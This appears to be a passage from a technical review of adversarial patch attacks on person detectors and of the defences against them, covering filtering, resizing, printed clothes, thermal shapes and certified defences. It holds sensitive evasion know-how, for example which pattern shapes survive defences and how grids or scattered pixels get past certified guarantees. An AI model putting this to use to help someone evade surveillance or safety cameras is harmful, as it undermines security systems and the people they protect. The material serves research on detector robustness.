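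| PGD₀ | 8.8 | 17.4 | 22.3 | 26.0 | 18.0 |
| Optimised outline | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 15.7 |

The fixed outline remained the best fixed mask under every defence, 13 to 22 points ahead of the 2×2 grid. JPEG compression made the thin patterns less effective, but the grid still hid far more people than the square. Bilateral filtering made people easier to hide with grids and strips.

The filters had a larger effect on the gap between the outline and scattered pixels. Without a defence, the fixed outline and PGD₀'s scattered pixels were nearly level. With any of the three filters, the outline was 6 to 12 points ahead. With PC Loss, which doesn't blur the image, PGD₀ led by 10.5 points.

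This is consistent with how blurring works. If a filter replaces each pixel with the plain average of the 3 × 3 square around it, an isolated dot keeps a ninth of its contrast, a line one pixel thick keeps a third, and the inside of a uniformly coloured block keeps all of it. Carlini and Wagner's scattered pixels fit less well, since Gaussian smoothing barely weakened them.

Zhang and colleagues give the width of the Gaussian filter as σ = 4, presumably in pixels. A full Gaussian of that width would leave a one-pixel line with about 10% of its contrast, yet the 2×2 grid worked as well after filtering as before, and the detector found exactly as many people in filtered clean images as in unfiltered ones. Perhaps the filter averaged over only a small window, making it much milder than σ = 4 suggests, but the paper gives no window size.

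The attacker also knew about each filter. JPEG rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a colour usually leaves the rounded result the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues got around this with BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), which runs the real filter on the image but uses a smooth substitute to compute gradients. For rounding, the substitute can return its input unchanged, which gives a gradient of 1. The attack can then find colours that still work after filtering. The table therefore shows how well each shape can adapt to a known filter. It doesn't show how well a finished pattern works after a filter that the attacker didn't expect.

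### Filters that the attacker does not expect

*DRIFT* (2026) describes a patch attack on models that control robots from camera images. With JPEG compression at quality 50, the attack succeeded 2% of the time if the attacker had ignored compression and 28.7% of the time if the attacker had optimised the patch through it.

In principle, compression should weaken attacks that use thin lines. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the benefit of compression mainly to the loss of fine detail, and a one-pixel line is largely fine detail. But sparse attacks also make very strong changes, and compression may weaken these without removing them. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (2018), which studies image classifiers, notes that compressing an image after a few-pixel attack does not generally restore the correct label.

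Resizing may be the bigger problem. Suppose a program halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 × 2 group of pixels. A vertical one-pixel line fills half of each group it crosses, so it loses half its contrast along its whole length. A 27 × 27 square shrinks to 14 × 14 pixels, and 169 of those 196 pixels contain no background. The attacker can't make up for the line's lost contrast with stronger colours if the line is already pure black or white.

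Averaging also smooths the texture inside the square, so a square can fail too if the attack depends on differences between neighbouring pixels. It has an advantage only if part of its effect comes from larger areas of colour.

Resizing an image even slightly shifts its pixels. When a program enlarges an image from 330 to 331 pixels, the new pixels almost coincide with the old ones near the edges but fall halfway between them in the middle. Interpolation there turns a one-pixel line into two columns at half strength. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) found that this resize was enough to stop adversarial images from transferring between classifiers.

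There is similar evidence for detectors. Winter and colleagues ran AFOG on DETR, whose mAP without an attack was 80.3%. The attack resizes the image first, and at that size it lowered the mAP to 13.23%. Resizing the altered images back to their original dimensions raised the mAP to 66.56%, which undid about four fifths of the damage. AFOG spreads faint noise over the whole image, and stronger changes might survive resizing better.

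The repeated pattern in *Area is all you need* still worked after compression but not after resizing. The paper suggests that resizing smoothed away locally important detail, or that the video software used a different interpolation method from the optimisation. It also suggests that some published patches may have failed for other researchers because the images were resized when the conference papers were compiled.

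A detector's own resizing is less of an obstacle, because an attacker with its weights can optimise through that step. The risk is a camera, video service or defender that resizes the picture beforehand. None of these experiments tests a square, a grid and scattered pixels of equal area under the same unexpected resize, so it is unknown how much of their advantage thin patterns would keep. The attacker could make the lines three pixels thick, so that at least one column stays at full strength when the picture is halved in size, but with the same number of pixels the lines could be only about a third as long.

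## Printed patches and defences against them

An attacker who prints a pattern can't choose individual pixels in the image. Distance, viewing angle, focus and lighting determine which pixels the pattern covers and what colours they take, and all of these change as the person moves. The main practical argument for compact patches is that they tolerate such changes much better than thin lines or scattered dots do.

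Moving a printed pattern away from the camera has much the same effect as shrinking the image. At twice the distance, a line that was one pixel thick loses half its contrast and a one-pixel dot loses three quarters, while most of a square patch keeps its contrast. At a fixed distance, a one-pixel dot that straddles four pixels equally shows only a quarter of its contrast in each.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *AdvDyn* that the fine stripes or grids used in earlier attacks on thermal cameras blur together or form false patterns at a distance, because these cameras have few pixels.

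The right pixel positions also change with the pose and background. An optimiser picks its 750 pixels for one photograph, and when the person turns or lifts an arm, an outline drawn for that photograph no longer follows the body.

A printed patch has to be more than compact. It also has to work across many images, as Thys and colleagues intended theirs to, so that the attacker can keep reusing it. MohajerAnsari and colleagues fitted each of their growing patches to a single image, so an attacker would need a new one for every frame. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) adds that patches in the form of papers, phones or posters attract little attention because these objects are so ordinary.

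### Physical tests of 2025 and 2026

Recent physical tests differ so much in distance and scoring that their success rates can't be ranked. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* uses the smallest patch among them, a printed 24 × 24 cm square. It would cover about 8% of the example person's silhouette, less than half the share of an ordinary person-hiding patch. The team tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m from the camera and at three angles, with 20 trials per combination. The paper reports high success rates, with the best results at 1 to 1.5 m and from the front.

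Most surveillance cameras are further away than 1.5 m, which the paper calls a typical far range for surveillance. With 20 trials, the standard error of a success rate can reach 11 percentage points, so small differences between angles could easily be due to chance.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, the 2025 benchmark of 11 defences, includes a test on 540 frames of 30 kinds of patches, photographed at 3, 6 and 9 m, from angles between −90° and 90° and under five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance, as average precision for people (AP, the accuracy figure for a single class) rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 m. They also weakened in brighter light.

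*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) attacks detectors on thermal cameras with a single piece of heat-blocking material, which appears as a cold area in the image. Colour plays no role, so the attack depends on the outline of the piece. The attack became stronger with distance. The shapes cover on average 0.1167 of the bounding box, or 2,918 pixels for the example person, which is almost the same as the 2,900 pixels of an ordinary square patch under the diagonal rule.

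The team cut out one of these shapes and filmed a person walking with it from 45 m to 15 m away. The table gives the share of cases in which YOLOv3 missed the person, at three confidence thresholds.

| Distance | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25–35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15–25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

The paper suggests that the attack fails at close range because the detector then has more detail of the person. Distant people are also harder to detect, and the table has no results for a person without the shape. In the team's other physical trials, though, a person without the shape stood next to the attacker at 20 to 40 m, and the detector consistently found that person with high confidence.

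The choice of threshold affects the success rate as much as distance does. At 35 to 45 m, the same recording gives a success rate of 100% or 10%, depending on the threshold. The paper criticises earlier infrared attacks for reporting results only at lenient thresholds. When the team reproduced one of these attacks, its digital success rate fell from about 95% at a threshold of 0.8 to 10% at 0.6.

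The team optimised the physical shape on a single image, yet it also worked on other people and in other poses, so a pattern fitted to one image can still work elsewhere. The team credits the random scaling and noise it applied during optimisation, but using one solid piece may also have helped. The team notes that a rival method produced a fragmented shape, which would be hard to use as a single patch.

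Chen and colleagues also used a coarse pattern of only 24 cells, each of which can appear warm or cold. With a fixed pattern, people evaded detection in 76.55% of cases on average across views and distances. When the pattern could change to suit the background, the rate rose to as much as 91.55%.

### Bigger patches and printed clothes

Most defences were developed against patches of one relative size. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested Feature Norm Clipping (FNC), which in principle works for any size, to find out whether these defences depend on patch size. FNC caps the unusually large values that patches tend to produce inside a network.

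The patch's edge increased in steps from 0.2 to 0.3 of the box diagonal. For the example person, this widens the patch from 38 to 57 cm and raises its share of the silhouette from 19% to 43.5%. Every patch had the same 300 × 300 grid of colours, so a larger patch covered more area but gave the optimiser no more colours to choose.

At the smallest patch size, FNC raised Faster R-CNN's AP for people from 37.30% to above 53%, even when the attacker had optimised the patch against the defended detector. Against these adaptive patches, the benefit shrank as the patch grew, and at 0.3 of the diagonal the defended detector did no better than the undefended one. Patches made without the defence in mind never brought the defended detector's AP below 60%, so a test that used only those patches would have missed this failure.

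Clothes are more practical than a 57 cm board and can cover more of the body. Zhang, Hu and colleagues printed a shirt and trousers with a pattern optimised on three versions of Faster R-CNN at once: the plain detector, one with FNC, and one trained adversarially, meaning on attacked images. They filmed two people turning in a circle 4 m from the camera, and counted a frame as a success for the attack if the detector reported no person box with confidence and IoU both above 0.5.

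The clothes hid the person from the undefended detector in 96.09% of frames. Against the nine defences, the rate ranged from 64.84% for adversarial training to 98.44% for FNC. From the front, the clothes succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. The defences worked best from the side, where less of the pattern is visible.

The published rates are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was calculated from about 128 frames. The frames show only two people, so the exact percentages could be quite different for other people.

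Two of the defences, SAC and NAPGuard, use a neural network to find patches and then remove them. Their success rates are identical to those of the undefended detector for all four sets of clothes in the study. The networks probably never flagged the clothes for removal.

Adversarial training failed when the attacker had prepared for it, but clothes that the team had optimised only on the undefended detector succeeded against it in just 5.47% of frames.

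### Finding a patch and repairing the damage

The 2025 benchmark tests defences on a larger scale. It digitally pastes 94 patches, made by 13 attacks on 11 detectors, into 94,000 images. Under hiding attacks, the detectors' AP for people averaged 30.74% without a defence. The three best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%, and the weakest to about 56%. On clean images the average was 92.70%.

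The defences that located patches most accurately did not always protect best. NAPGuard found patches most precisely, but attacks had the lowest success rate against NutNet, which was only average at finding them. The defences also locate large patches more easily than small ones but protect against them less well. One likely reason is that most of the defences paint over the patch once they have found it. Painting over a patch that covers half of a person's body leaves the detector much less to work with than painting over one that covers 5%.

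Shape is a possible weakness too, because some defences can only mark rectangles. The benchmark's supplementary material gives the AP for people after several defences had processed patches of different shapes:

| Defence | Square | Rectangle | Circle | Dog-shaped | Cartoon figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 81.94 | 64.14 | 83.12 | 82.83 | 83.42 |
| PAD | 79.85 | 59.04 | 78.58 | 84.19 | 85.28 |
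| NAPGuard | 78.54 | 52.21 | 75.49 | 74.09 | 77.36 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 67.21 | 18.29 | 61.35 | 69.38 | 64.54 |
| SAC | 48.89 | 4.17 | 40.42 | 52.36 | 54.20 |

According to the supplement, NAPGuard does worse on irregular shapes because it outputs rectangular boxes and was trained only on rectangular patches. The table gives this explanation limited support. Compared with the square, NAPGuard lost 26 points on the rectangle, which should have suited it, but only one to five points on the other three shapes. All five defences did worst on the rectangle.

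Each shape comes from a different attack, so the differences may have little to do with shape. Training data seems to matter more. When the team retrained SAC on its own larger collection of patches, AP under the same rectangular attack rose from 4.17% to 71.29%, even though the collection didn't include that attack. For NAPGuard, it rose from 52.21% to 73.16%. None of the shapes is a grid or a set of scattered pixels, so the benchmark doesn't test these defences against either.

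Some defences rely explicitly on the pattern being continuous. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, split the image into fine and coarse detail and blur the regions where either is unusually strong. Before deciding which regions to blur, they average each map of detail over 3 × 3 neighbouring cells, because printed patterns usually cover continuous areas. This reduces noise but can also weaken the signal from an isolated dot.

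Combined with an adversarially trained detector, the method improved AP by 21.73% over earlier defences, even against attacks designed to defeat it. The tests used patches and clothing textures, where the assumption of continuity is reasonable.

### Proving that no patch of a given size can hide an object

The defences described so far can fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. A certified defence comes with a proof that covers every attack of a certain kind. For hiding attacks, the proofs in *DetectorGuard* and *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) assume that the attacker can put any colours into one region of limited size, which may be over the object, close to it or far from it.

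DetectorGuard runs an ordinary detector alongside a second network that estimates whether each part of the image contains an object. If the second network detects an object where the detector has no box, the system raises an alert. The system is guaranteed to either find part of the object or raise an alert.

The proof depends on two properties of the second network. Its receptive fields are small, so a patch can affect only a limited block of its features. It also replaces negative evidence for an object with zero, so the worst an attacker can do is reduce the affected evidence to zero. Certifying an object means setting to zero everything that a patch in a given position could affect, then checking whether enough evidence remains. If enough remains for every allowed position, no patch texture can hide the object without triggering an alert.

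ObjectSeeker masks parts of the image instead of using alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image into two parts, and the program covers each part in turn and runs the detector on the other, which makes 120 masked images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely. For a patch on someone's chest, one mask might cover everything above the waist and leave only the legs visible.

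The program then has to merge many partial boxes without letting the attacker interfere. If b is a box from a masked image and B a box from the full image, it discards b as a duplicate when

area of (b ∩ B) / area of b > 0.6

It groups the remaining boxes and outputs the smallest box around each group or, strictly, their union. An attacker could try to create a false box B that causes the program to discard a good b. But B would have to cover more than 60% of b, so it would cover part of the object itself. Whatever the attacker does, the output must therefore contain a box that covers at least this share of the object's true box G:

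(0.6 · area of b − area of b outside G) / area of G

Suppose the true box is 100 × 250 pixels and the detector finds the legs in a 100 × 120 box entirely inside it. The guaranteed share is 0.6 × 12,000 / 25,000, or 28.8%. If 2,000 pixels of the leg box lay outside the true box, the share would be 20.8%. Certifying the object requires finding such a box for every allowed patch position, using only masks that cover the whole patch. In the main tests, any share above zero is enough, so the guarantee is much weaker than the usual requirement of 0.5 IoU.

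The table shows the percentage of objects with a guarantee against a square patch that covers 1% of the image. Both defences used the same one-stage detector, YOLOR, and neither had to guarantee the right class.

| Defence | VOC, far | VOC, close | VOC, over | COCO, far | COCO, close | COCO, over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DetectorGuard | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | 61.9 | 49.8 | 21.5 | 44.6 | 31.8 | 18.1 |

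When the patch is on the object, the better defence can guarantee detection of only about a fifth of objects. The figures are low partly because patch size is measured as a share of the image, and a patch that takes up 1% of the image can completely cover a small object.

An object without a guarantee may still be safe from every existing attack. In the 2025 benchmark, the certified defence ObjectSeeker raised Faster R-CNN's AP against one patch attack from 43.67% to 71.45%, while NutNet, which offers no proof, raised it to 86.12%. ObjectSeeker also needs far more computing time, although Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues reached 25 images per second with eight graphics cards and other optimisations.

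### The same pixels outside the guarantee

The guarantee can cover long, thin patches. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues tested nine rectangles of equal area, from 16 times as wide as tall to 16 times as tall as wide. When the patch was over the object and certification required the right class, the share of VOC objects certified ranged from 16.8% to 21.3%, and was 18.0% for the square.

A grid is harder to mask without hiding the person too, because it surrounds pixels that it doesn't change. Suppose three vertical and three horizontal lines cross the example person's whole box. They repaint only a few percent of it, but any mask that covers one side of a dividing line and contains all the grid lines also hides the whole person from the detector. For ObjectSeeker's masks, this grid is therefore equivalent to a solid patch over the entire box. The same applies to dots scattered from head to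 foot.

DetectorGuard's proof fails for a similar reason. Suppose each feature of its second network depends on a square of 32 × 32 pixels, and neighbouring squares start 8 pixels apart. A patch 27 pixels wide can then affect at most 8 × 8 = 64 of the roughly 390 features in the person's box. But 32 single dots, spaced 32 pixels apart, can touch every feature, and the attacker has 750 dots. Three vertical lines, which also take 750 pixels, touch nearly all the features. If the proof sets every touched feature to zero, almost no evidence remains.

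Thirty-two dots may not fool the network, because the proof assumes the worst case for every dot, while a single dot may in practice barely change a feature.

ObjectSeeker can in principle cover several patches by combining masks. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues tested this with two squares of 0.5% each, which have the same total area as one square of 1%. With two squares, 5.1% of objects were certified against patches placed over them, compared with 18.0% for one square. For patches close to the object, the shares were 24.6% with two squares and 46.7% with one. The comparison is rough because the two-patch test used only 200 images. Combining masks also quickly becomes impractical, because 120 masks already form more than 7,000 pairs and hundreds of separate dots would require far larger combinations.

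### Training a network against sparse changes

Adversarial training doesn't require the changed pixels to be in one place, so it offers a more direct defence against scattered pixels. Researchers have studied it mainly on image classifiers. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) report CIFAR-10 results for two existing training methods against a combination of strong sparse attacks that could change up to 20 pixels. A model trained with the better method classified 61.7% of images correctly, compared with 36.2% for the other.

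Both methods are slow because they use 20 optimisation steps to create each attacked training image. With a single step, the results fell to 31.0% and 0%. The network that scored 0% had learned to resist the one-step attack used in training, but not stronger ones. It classified 90.4% of images correctly under that one-step attack, but only 77.5% of clean images.

This kind of failure arises with faint noise over the whole image because the training attack uses changes of the wrong size. For sparse changes, Zhong and colleagues found that varying the size did not expose the weakness, and they concluded that the one-step attack had chosen the wrong pixels. Sparse attackers face the same difficulty when they search for a mask.

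They also explain why sparse training is unstable. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two nearly identical sets of network weights, and δ₁ and δ₂ the most damaging perturbations for each. The difference between the training gradients at θ₁ and θ₂ is at most

A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C

where A, B and C are constants that depend on the network. As the weights get closer together, the first term disappears, but the second can remain large if a tiny change in the weights makes a completely different set of pixels the most damaging.

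For colour values between 0 and 1, changes to two separate sets of 20 pixels can be up to √120, or about 11, apart in L2 distance, while two noise patterns limited to 8/255 per value can be at most 3.5 apart on images of this size. Training can therefore change direction much more abruptly with sparse attacks. Zhong and colleagues use less extreme training labels and a loss that balances clean and attacked images to reduce this problem, which brings one-step training closer to the slower version.

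None of these figures applies directly to detectors. The clothing study tested an adversarially trained detector on printed textures, not on sparse changes, and that detector was trained against faint noise of at most 4/255 per colour value.

### Practical cost

In the physical world, the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. A printed shirt and trousers repaint most of a person's body, yet wearing them takes no more effort than wearing other clothes. Changing 750 dots covers only 5% of the example person, but the dots would move off the chosen pixels as soon as the person took a step.

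To control individual pixels, an attacker has to alter the image after the camera captures it. Zhang, Chang and colleagues point out that this requires hacking into the camera system. Someone with that access could replace the whole image with one of an empty street, so they would have no reason to change only 5% of a pedestrian's pixels.

Researchers who use sparse attacks can reply that they limit the number of pixels to measure how much a detector's output depends on a small part of the image, not to model such an intruder. In the equal-area comparison by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, testing only squares would have made Faster R-CNN look fairly robust. The optimised outline exposed a weakness, whether or not anyone could exploit it in the street.

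Digital results are an unreliable guide to physical ones, even for patterns designed to be printed, and this limits the conclusions one can draw from sparse attacks. In the digital version of the clothing study, a defence called Jedi gave the best protection against the pattern optimised on three models. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested the printed clothes, Jedi came fifth out of nine, and the clothes hid people in 87.50% of frames despite it.
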